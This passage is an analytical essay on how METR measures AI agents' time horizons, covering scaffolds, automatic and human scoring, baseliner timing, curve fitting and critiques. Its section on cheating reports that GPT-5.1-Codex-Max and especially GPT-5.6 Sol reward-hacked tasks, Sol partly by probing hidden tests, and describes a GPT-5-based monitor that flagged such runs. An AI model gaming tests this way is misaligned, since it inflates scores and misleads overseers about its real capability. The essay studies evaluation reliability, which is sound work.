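| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not reported | 320 |

On the first suite, o3's horizon fell by about a sixth in the move and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by a third. The evidence is stronger for o3's drop, even though it is the smaller change. When METR compared success rates task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain may therefore be mostly luck on a few influential tasks. METR suspects that GPT-4o and o3 are somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts, which differed between the two platforms.

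The two platforms' near-identical results on the enlarged suite are reassuring, but METR reports them for only three older models. Overall, the comparison suggests that a gap of 20% or 30% between two models is too small to mean much if METR tested them under different conditions.

### Cheating and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the agent succeeded by cheating. For the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, an automatic monitor built on GPT-5 checked 385 runs and flagged 27. People reviewed those 27 and concluded that 14 were reward hacking. The monitor had caught 95% of known cases in an earlier test, so it probably missed few cases, at least of the kinds METR already knew about.

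Those 14 runs were about 4% of the total, yet marking them as failures reduced the model's horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. It also cut the upper end of the confidence interval from ten hours to six. METR considered these cases unambiguous, and its conclusions about risk would have been the same either way.

That was not so with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. Some of Sol's attempts were aimed at finding out what the hidden tests contained. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

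| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs and differ only in how cheating is scored. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

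The rule matters so much because a strong model solves nearly all the shorter tasks, so the point where its success rate falls to 50% depends on a few long ones. Rescoring a few of those from failure to success can push that point past the lengths the suite can measure reliably. The horizon is then mostly extrapolated from the fitted curve.

None of the three ways of scoring runs with cheating is obviously right. Counting them as failures makes sense if the question is whether the agent did the work, but an agent that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and could also bias the result if Sol cheated mainly where it would otherwise have failed.

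METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats. If so, two careful evaluators could get very different time horizons for Sol even if they agreed on the rule.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

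### Faulty tests

Automatic scoring can also reject good work. In METR's comparison of scaffolds, a scoring program marked some correct answers wrong because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the error only because it looked for tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven problematic tasks. Some were ambiguous, and others required tools that the agent didn't have. Removing the seven tasks raised the model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because it only looked at failures, so it misses tasks that are wrongly easy. Removing the same tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models didn't change.

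If METR removed the seven tasks and also counted reward hacking as success, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon would be about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the published figure.

Public benchmarks have the same problem. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified no longer measures progress among the best models (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). It blamed badly designed tests and contamination, which means that models have seen the problems during training. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so high scores are hard to interpret.

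Faulty tests may be less common among problems that models don't keep failing. OpenAI had picked out the problems most likely to have faulty tests. When METR asked developers to review a small sample of rejected solutions to 27 SWE-bench Verified problems, the developers found a valid solution to only one of the problems.

### When people review work that passed

A test can also accept work that a person would reject. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR ran the maintainers' own tests on the agent's work, excluding runs in which the agent had found the original human solution online.

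The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, roughly what its one-hour horizon would predict. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar conventions, and one did not do its main job correctly.

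METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. The agent had therefore done useful work, but less than its score suggested. The sample is tiny, the repair times are rough guesses, and both projects have stricter standards than most software projects. The reviewers also knew they were reviewing an AI's work.

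METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) fixes several of these weaknesses. METR paid four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and they were not told whether a person or an AI had written it.

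METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic scoring. Reasons for rejection ranged from untidy code to breaking other parts of the project or failing to solve the problem. The maintainers were more lenient than usual, since METR had asked them not to penalise patches for lacking tests.

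The gap between automatic scores and scores under human review may be growing, but the evidence is weak. Scores under human review rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores. That difference shrinks to about 4 points, well within the margin of error, when METR includes only models that were the best available at release. In one of the three projects, the gap was narrowing.

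METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises the patch, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The experiment does show that passing the automatic tests is considerably easier than writing a patch that a maintainer would accept.

METR can't easily switch to human review for its whole suite. The choice of reviewer matters. When Kwa and colleagues had people score solutions to problems in METR's own code, different maintainers' scores correlated at around 90%, but outside contractors' scores correlated at only 50–60%. Paying maintainers to judge 1,000 runs for every new model would be slow and expensive.

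Both experiments cover only software, and the gap probably differs by field. Code that passes its tests may still be hard to maintain, whereas an attacker who has captured the flag doesn't need tidy code. In machine-learning research, a faster training script or a lower loss is often close to what the researcher wanted, but someone must still understand the method and trust the result. Success on an hour-long software task may therefore leave more work unfinished than success on an hour-long security task, even though the two count equally on METR's scale.

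## How human completion time is measured

Kwa and colleagues based their human times for the first suite on more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. About 250 of these were at SWAA questions, which take seconds, so nearly all the hours come from HCAST and RE-Bench.

### The baseliners and their pay

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The software engineers had more experience than the other two groups, and this difference could distort comparisons between fields in a mixed suite. If less experienced people work more slowly, a security task gets a longer human completion time than an equally demanding software task, and agents that solve it look more capable.

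Baseliners worked on Vivaria, the platform METR then used to run its agents. METR recorded the baseliners' screens and audio, and staff reviewed the recordings for cheating.

METR paid by the hour and added bonuses. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, gives the rates for HCAST as $50 to $100 an hour, plus $25 to $150 an hour in bonuses. A baseliner who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time that all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest also received the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. Suppose a baseliner earns $80 an hour and the average for the task is two hours:

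| Outcome | Pay for the task | Pay per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up after 30 minutes | $40 | $80 |
| Succeeds in three hours | $240 + $80 = $320 | $107 |
| Succeeds in 90 minutes, but someone else is faster | $120 + $80 = $200 | $133 |
| Succeeds in 90 minutes and is the fastest | $120 + $80 + $160 = $360 | $240 |

Witkin points out that most baseliners could not expect to be the fastest, so they earned more by going slowly. The second and third rows show this for a single task, but a faster worker earns more per hour, and so earns more overall if there is another task to start. Kwa and colleagues worry instead that baseliners who expected to fail had good reason to guess quickly or give up, and move on to a task with a better chance of a bonus. The scheme may therefore have lengthened some successful attempts, but it also produced failures that had little to do with the difficulty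 of the task.

### Three ways of running the clock

The three collections use different procedures:

| | HCAST | RE-Bench | SWAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who METR timed | Outside professionals | Outside professionals from the same pool | METR's own staff |
| What they had to do | Reach a target score | Get the best score they could | Answer one question |
| When the clock stopped | When they submitted their work | After a fixed eight hours | When they chose an answer |
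| AI tools | Forbidden | Allowed | Not reported |
| Human time | Average of successful attempts | Eight hours for every task | Average of successful attempts |

In RE-Bench, the attempts determine the pass mark instead of the human time.

SWAA needed its own web app because METR's usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much for timing a two-second task. The clock starts only after the person has read the general instructions. Staff made four attempts in total at each multiple-choice question, with one choice per attempt to prevent repeated guessing. They made three attempts at each fill-in question, and could keep answering within an attempt until they got it right or skipped it.

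In HCAST, by contrast, the measured time includes reading the instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how baseliners spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a task with a human time of ten minutes might contain as little as two and a half minutes of actual work. Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one address to another).

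HCAST times include reading the instructions, which mainly inflates the times of short tasks because reading takes up a larger share of them. SWAA times leave out most of this reading, so the jump from SWAA's seconds to HCAST's minutes comes partly from a difference in what METR timed.

### From several attempts to one number

To combine several successful attempts, METR uses the geometric mean. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean adds *n* times and divides by *n*, whereas the geometric mean multiplies them and takes the *n*th root. Suppose three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 240 minutes. The arithmetic mean is 110 minutes, and the geometric mean is

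(30 × 60 × 240)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 76 minutes

A single slow person affects the geometric mean less than it affects the arithmetic mean. If the slowest had taken 480 minutes instead of 240, the arithmetic mean would have risen by 80 minutes, to 190, but the geometric mean by only about 20, to 95. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because baseliners' times are roughly log-normal, so people tend to differ by a factor, such as twice as long, rather than by a fixed number of minutes. They also found that it predicts agents' success better than the arithmetic mean.

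Like METR, *Think Fast* discards failed attempts, keeping 495 of 733, but it takes the arithmetic mean of the successful ones. This would give the task above a human time of 110 minutes, 45% more than METR's method would. Security contests often record the time of the first team to solve a problem, which would be 30 minutes for this task.

Now suppose a fourth person works on the task for 480 minutes and fails. METR drops the attempt, and the human time stays at 76 minutes. Yet this person would have needed more than 480 minutes to succeed, if they could have succeeded at all. Even if METR counted the attempt as a success at 480 minutes, the result would be

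(30 × 60 × 240 × 480)<sup>1/4</sup> = 120 minutes

Dropping the failure has made the human time more than a third lower.

Kwa and colleagues at METR kept 286 of about 460 HCAST attempts, leaving out failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. They give two reasons for leaving out failures. Using them properly would require enough attempts at each task to estimate how the chance of success grows with time, and that many would be difficult to collect. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI model, such as getting bored, being interrupted, or having the wrong expertise.

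METR acknowledges that counting only successful attempts makes its human times too short, particularly for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. An agent that solves such a task is therefore credited with less human time than the task really takes. Since the bias is larger for longer tasks, METR may also be underestimating how fast agents improve.

### Tasks without a measured time

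For some tasks, METR has no successful human attempt, either because everyone who tried failed or because nobody tried. A researcher estimates the human time for these tasks, sometimes after consulting an expert. The evidence for the estimate includes times for similar tasks and for staff test runs that did not follow the baseliners' rules.

In its first suite, METR relied on estimated completion times for 21 tasks, all from HCAST. The proportion of tasks with estimated times has since more than doubled. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical reanalysis of METR's data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), puts it at 29% of the enlarged suite, or about 66 tasks. They report that about four people typically attempted each task with a measured time.

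Long tasks rely most on estimates. In the enlarged suite, METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 have estimates. In the first suite, 6 of 14 such tasks had measured times. Long tasks matter most for the horizons of the strongest agents.

When METR enlarged the suite, it revised the human completion times of 26 of the 155 tasks it kept. It had also changed half of those 26 tasks.

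Alexander Barry measured the accuracy of human times in a March 2026 research note for METR. He assumed that each task has a true length, and that the time of each successful attempt equals this length multiplied by a random factor. He estimated the typical size of this factor from the spread in times among people who completed the same task. To check METR's estimated times, he used tasks that METR had estimated before it obtained successful attempts.

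Barry found that 80% of single attempts were within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. The true length of a task estimated at two hours could easily be 30 minutes or eight hours. Averaging several attempts reduces the error considerably. By his figures, the average of three successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length in 80% of cases, or between 67 minutes and a little over three and a half hours for a two-hour task.

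This test may make the estimates look more accurate than they are. Barry could check them only on tasks that somebody eventually completed, but the tasks that still rely on estimates include some that everyone who tried failed to complete. His "true" lengths also come only from successful attempts, so they too are biased by leaving out failures.

Barry thinks random errors probably make the human times too long for most of the longest tasks. If a suite has many six-hour tasks and very few twelve-hour ones, most of the tasks that appear to take twelve hours will be six-hour tasks with overestimated times. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one from dropping failed attempts, and it is unclear which is larger. For tasks whose times are estimates, METR has no human attempts, failed or successful, to use in correcting or checking them.

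Barry estimated how much the errors matter by adding further random errors to the human times, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but hardly changed the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. He warns against relying on the exact figures, because the same amount of added error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. In a simpler test, he capped every human time at eight hours, which reduced recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

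Whether human times are measured or estimated can also change conclusions about how agents fail. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) used repeated runs from the enlarged suite to test whether an agent's risk of failure per minute of human time rises as a task goes on. Under his assumptions, the data pointed to a rising risk for nine of the ten strongest models. When he used only tasks with measured times, the data no longer pointed to a rising risk for any of the ten. Zhao could not determine whether this change came from errors in the estimates or a different mix of tasks, and the smaller number of tasks may also be partly responsible.

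### The baseliners' own time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for agents. It was about 90 minutes, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. On this measure, OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had overtaken experienced professionals by early 2025.

METR does not draw that conclusion. It considers the baseliners' horizon artificially low because so many of their failures seemed to result from the pay scheme. It therefore uses people to determine how long a task takes, but not how often to expect a person to succeed.

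*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people also succeed less often as tasks get longer and harder, so there is no reason to think that a person would reach 50% on METR-style tasks lasting a month. An agent could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite 50% horizon. The essay therefore proposes comparing the success rates of agents and people at each length, and finding the length up to which the agent is more reliable.

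METR's curves make this simple to calculate. For agents and baseliners alike, METR models the log-odds of success, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as a straight line that falls as the logarithm of human time increases. If *x* is that logarithm, the two lines are

agent: *a*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>A</sub>*x*  people: *a*<sub>H</sub> − *b*<sub>H</sub>*x*

and they cross at

*x* = (*a*<sub>A</sub> − *a*<sub>H</sub>) / (*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>H</sub>)

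The essay puts the baseliners' 50% horizon at 98 minutes and GPT-5's, on the first suite, at 137 minutes. But the baseliners' success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so GPT-5 is more reliable only on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. From model to model, the task length at which model and baseliners are equally reliable doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months.

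Such figures are also fragile, because the formula's denominator is close to zero when the two slopes are almost equal. Claude Opus 4.5 has a slope of 0.40 and the baseliners 0.38, which puts the crossing point at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The essay warns against taking this literally. It also considers people more reliable than METR's baseliners, whose curve implies a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. If better motivated people succeeded on half of these tasks, Opus 4.5 would be more reliable than they are only on tasks of up to 36 minutes.

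The essay is right that a fixed 50% success standard does not show when agents match people. But its alternative depends almost entirely on how often people succeed at long tasks, and METR's baseliners provide the least evidence about that. A useful comparison would require new attempts by people who are paid to keep trying.

### Employees and outsiders

Baseliners are new to each project, and an experiment with METR's own code shows how much this can matter. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (requests to fix or change something) from one of METR's code repositories. One issue contained two separate jobs, which made six tasks. They knew how long the repository's maintainers had taken on each task, and asked outside contractors to do the same tasks. Maintainers scored the results by hand, giving 1 to work they could accept as it was, 0.75 to work with only trivial flaws, and 0.25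 to work that needed small changes first.

They report contractors' times for four of the six tasks:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The ratio was smallest for issue 8, but the contractor's work on that issue was not yet acceptable, so the full job would have taken longer. For the second part of issue 9, the contractor did a slightly different version of the task.

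Kwa and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The maintainers' times predicted the models' results poorly. Issue 11 was the easiest task for the maintainers, who needed less than five minutes to write simple comments in ten files, but the models failed it in all of about 30 attempts. The contractor took an hour and a half on it, so the models' failure is unsurprising. A time horizon therefore seems to correspond better to the work of a capable outsider than to the work of an employee who knows the project.

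The contractors often had to look up how the project's tools worked, while the models knew the tools but struggled to work within a large codebase. The agreement between the contractors' times and the models' results may therefore be partly a coincidence, but it is hard to tell from four comparisons in a single repository.

The ratios also do not show by how much METR's human times are too long, because METR designs HCAST tasks to need little background knowledge and did not select these issues that way. Kwa and colleagues also mention that their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the human times.

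### When the errors are uneven: SWE-bench Verified

An error that lengthens every human time by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. An error that varies with task length can change it, as happened when METR tried to reproduce its trend on SWE-bench Verified.

The annotators' four time bands in that benchmark assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues turned each band into a single figure by taking the geometric mean of its two ends, which gave 3.9 minutes for the band of under 15 minutes. They then had baseliners attempt six of the problems:

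| Annotators' band | Time assigned | Baseliners' mean time | Problems attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes | 4 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | Not measured | 0 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes | 2 |
| Over 4 hours | 480 minutes | Not measured | 0 |

The four easy problems took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. The baseliners took more than eight times the assigned time on the easy problems, but only about 10% longer on the hard ones. Part of the difference comes from the definition of the assigned time, which assumes a few hours already spent with the code. The baseliners had not had those hours. Getting to know the code can take longer than a small fix, but it adds proportionally less to a two-hour job.

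Weak models can solve only the easy problems, so the short times assigned to these reduce their horizons most:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

Between GPT-4 and o1, the time horizon doubled a little over twice on METR's tasks and more than five times on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified across six models. On METR's tasks, the doubling time was 143 days for models from 2024.

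A rough calculation shows that the error could explain the whole gap. Suppose that the baseliners' time *T* is related to the assigned time *t* by

*T* = *c* × *t*<sup>γ</sup>

where *c* and γ are constants. If γ is 1, all the times are wrong by the same factor *c*. If γ is less than 1, the real times are closer together than the assigned ones. Each doubling of a horizon in assigned time then multiplies the real horizon by only 2<sup>γ</sup>, so the real doubling time is the apparent one divided by γ. The two bands with baseliners' times give

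γ = log(131.6 / 32.9) / log(120 / 3.9) ≈ 0.4

and 70 days divided by 0.4 is about 175 days, slower than on METR's own tasks. Six problems are far too few to support a precise correction. But Kwa and colleagues, who offer the annotators' times only as a possible explanation, are right not to treat 70 days as evidence that agents improve faster on real software problems.

### Witkin's critique

Witkin concludes that the data on human times are so poor that METR's graph "cannot be saved". The HCAST team recruited its 140 baseliners mainly through the professional networks of METR employees. They made 563 attempts, about four each, so one person's habits can affect several tasks. METR used 286 successful attempts for 97 tasks, which Witkin takes to mean about three per task. The average is closer to four if the 21 tasks with no measured time are excluded. He objects that nobody can generalise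 about how long "humans" take from so few people, largely from the same circles. He also argues that hourly pay, unfamiliar projects and time spent reading instructions all made the human times too long, which makes agents look too capable.

METR's baseliners are not a random sample of software engineers, or of people in general. Witkin is right that the published confidence intervals ignore errors in the human times, because METR treats those times as fixed when it calculates the intervals. Barry confirms this and calls it an important source of uncertainty. Barry's estimate of the errors assumes that they are independent, which they are not if the same people timed many tasks.

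Witkin considers errors in only one direction. Dropping failed attempts and hiring unusually skilled people both bias the measurement the other way, making human times too short. Witkin's argument also doesn't show that agents should be compared with specialists who already know a project. Comparing them with a competent newcomer is reasonable, provided that readers don't interpret the horizon as how long the tasks would take an employee.

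Readers of an earlier version replied that the human times might all be wrong in the same way, which would leave the doubling time correct. Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven. A very short task cannot be done much faster, but a specialist might do a supposedly long one in a fraction of the listed time. If so, the real times are closer together than METR's, and agents are improving more slowly than the graph shows.

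SWE-bench Verified shows that such an error is possible. By the same formula, if specialists needed a full minute for a one-minute task but only two hours for an eight-hour one, γ would be about 0.78, and a doubling time of seven months would become nine. For the doubling time to reach 14 months, a specialist would have to finish an eight-hour task in about 22 minutes. Differences close to that size have been observed, since maintainers were up to 18 times faster on METR's internal issues. But those issues depended on knowledge of the project, which METR tries to keep out of its suite. Witkin's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt the exact doubling time, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the growth altogether.

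Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the baseliners whose ability they were most confident in, then with the fastest successful time for each task, and then with the slowest. The results were largely the same. These tests show that the trend does not depend on a few unusual people, but they cannot detect a bias that all the baseliners share.

Witkin adds that many HCAST tasks or their solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. This would distort the agents' success rates but not the human times. When Barry left out the tasks that METR counts as public, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, mainly because it had done very well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

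METR did not comment on the article before publication. One reader suggested in the comments that Witkin turn his criticism into predictions, such as how much faster a group chosen and paid differently would complete the same tasks. METR or another research group could test such a prediction by paying engineers from outside METR's networks a fixed fee to repeat some of the long tasks.

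## How success rates become a time horizon

METR fits a curve that describes how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer.

### The logistic curve

Kwa and colleagues use the formula

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the agent's probability of success, *t* is the task's human time, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

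σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

If a task is as long as the agent's horizon, then *t* = *h* and the two logarithms cancel, so the formula gives σ(0) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2 for any slope.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.7, with logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of the task length subtracts 0.7 from the number inside σ. This divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e<sup>0.7</sup>, which is almost exactly 2:

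| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The agent's 80% horizon is therefore about 30 minutes. For any slope, an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so

80% horizon = *h* / 2<sup>1.386/β</sup>

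With a slope of 0.7, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 3.9. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.7 and 0.54. METR puts the average slope on the first suite at roughly 0.6, which gives a divisor of about 5.

A low slope means that the time a task takes humans only weakly predicts whether an agent can do it. When METR compared fields, it left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%, and an agent with a two-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of less than three minutes.

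### Fitting the curve to the results

METR chooses the *h* and β that make the agent's actual successes and failures as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. In symbols, it maximises the sum over all tasks of

*w* × (*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*))

where *S* is the agent's observed success rate on the task, *p* is the rate the curve predicts, and *w* is the task's weight, which is lower for tasks from large families.

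This method penalizes confident mistakes severely. Suppose the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of easy tasks and the agent succeeds on 90% of them. The penalty is about as large as if the curve had predicted 50%. The fit reduces this penalty by making the whole curve shallower, which lowers the predictions for the easiest tasks but also changes those for the hardest tasks.

Barry's March 2026 note for METR shows how strong this effect can be. He changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. This only improved the agent's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The original curve was shallow partly because of a few failures on very easy tasks, and a shallow curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so it provides little evidence to correct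 the curve at the long end.

The reverse can happen too. Kwa's note for METR explains that an agent that gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon can get a lower 80% horizon. If new successes on long tasks gave the agent in the table a 50% horizon of 150 minutes and a slope of 0.5, its 80% horizon would drop from 30 minutes to 22, even if it did as well as before on short tasks. METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements.

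### Difficulty fixed in advance

METR's formula is adapted from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for analysing exams. A raw exam score depends on which questions happened to be on the paper. The standard two-parameter model allows for this by giving each student an ability η and each question a difficulty α and a slope β:

*p* = σ(β<sub>question</sub>(η<sub>student</sub> − α<sub>question</sub>))

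A question's slope measures how well it separates strong students from weak ones. Almost everyone can answer "What is 3 × 2?", so it barely separates them. The statistician estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the record of who answered which questions correctly.

METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, and estimates only each agent's ability and slope. Because ability is on the same scale as difficulty, METR can express ability in minutes. The slope belongs to the agent instead of the task, so for 12 agents and 170 tasks, METR's method estimates 24 quantities, compared with about 350 in the standard model.

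METR can also calculate each agent's horizon separately, whereas in ordinary item response theory the difficulties depend on everyone's answers, so adding a new agent can change the scores of the old ones. Nguyen and Fithian compare METR's approach with the Lexile framework, which ties reading ability to an external scale. They contrast it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, an item-response measure of AI progress that has no such scale. The index can combine many benchmarks without timing anyone, but a score of 150 on it has no obvious meaning.

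METR gives up the ability to learn from the agents' results that a task is harder or easier than its length suggests. If every agent fails a two-hour security task and completes a two-hour software task, the formula still treats the two tasks as equally difficult. METR also loses the standard tools for identifying the most informative tasks, which could help it design a smaller suite.

*BRIDGE* (2026) takes the opposite approach, first estimating difficulty from models' results on several benchmarks and then relating that difficulty to human time. It finds a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's long-run trend. Researchers can use this method to infer human times for benchmarks on which nobody has timed people, provided that difficulty relates to human time in the same way there.

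### The bootstrap

METR's confidence intervals come from a three-level bootstrap over task families, tasks and runs. In each round, METR draws 79 families at random with replacement from the 79 in the enlarged suite, so some appear several times and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family, and runs within each task, in the same way. It then recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

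Each level of resampling accounts for a different source of chance variation. Resampling only the runs would show how much an agent varies between attempts, but would ignore the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Resampling individual tasks without regard to families would treat ten crosswords from the same family as ten independent pieces of evidence.

The intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to about twice it, and they are wider for strong agents. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end was 4.4 times the estimate on the first suite. METR reports that the long tasks added in the enlarged suite reduced this to 2.3 times.

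Every round uses the same form of curve, so the intervals don't account for any error in that choice. They also don't account for errors in the human times.

### Why comparisons are firmer than absolute values

Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for agents, but agents tend to fail the same ones. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they can complete. So if METR happened to choose two-hour tasks that were unusually easy for agents, almost every agent's measured horizon would be too long.

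Suppose two agents have horizons of 2 and 3 hours, and an easier selection of tasks would have raised both by half, to 3 and 4.5 hours. The choice of tasks changes each horizon by an hour or more, but the second agent's horizon is 1.5 times the first's in both cases. METR calculates each agent's interval separately, so the published intervals don't show how stable this ratio is. Two intervals can overlap a lot even if one agent does better in almost every redrawn suite.

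The shared errors cancel only to the extent that the agents have similar strengths. On four of RE-Bench's machine-learning research tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Including more such tasks would raise Opus 4.6's horizon much more than Opus 4.5's. Even a comparison between two agents on a mixed suite therefore depends partly on how many tasks come from each field.

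### A mistake in the fitting

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly favoured shallow curves, because its program subtracted β<sup>2</sup> from the quantity it was maximising. This is a form of regularization, a penalty on extreme values that statisticians often use to stop a fit from following chance patterns in the data. There was no good reason to pull slopes towards zero, since a slope of zero would mean that agents do equally well on tasks of every length.

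The error's effect depended on the agent. Most tasks are shorter than a strong agent's horizon, so a shallower curve through those results takes longer to fall to 50%, which makes the horizon too long. For weak agents, most tasks are longer than the horizon, and the error tended to make it too short. Correcting the error reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It generally raised 80% horizons, with larger changes for earlier models. METR's January 2026 figures, such as 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, predate the correction.

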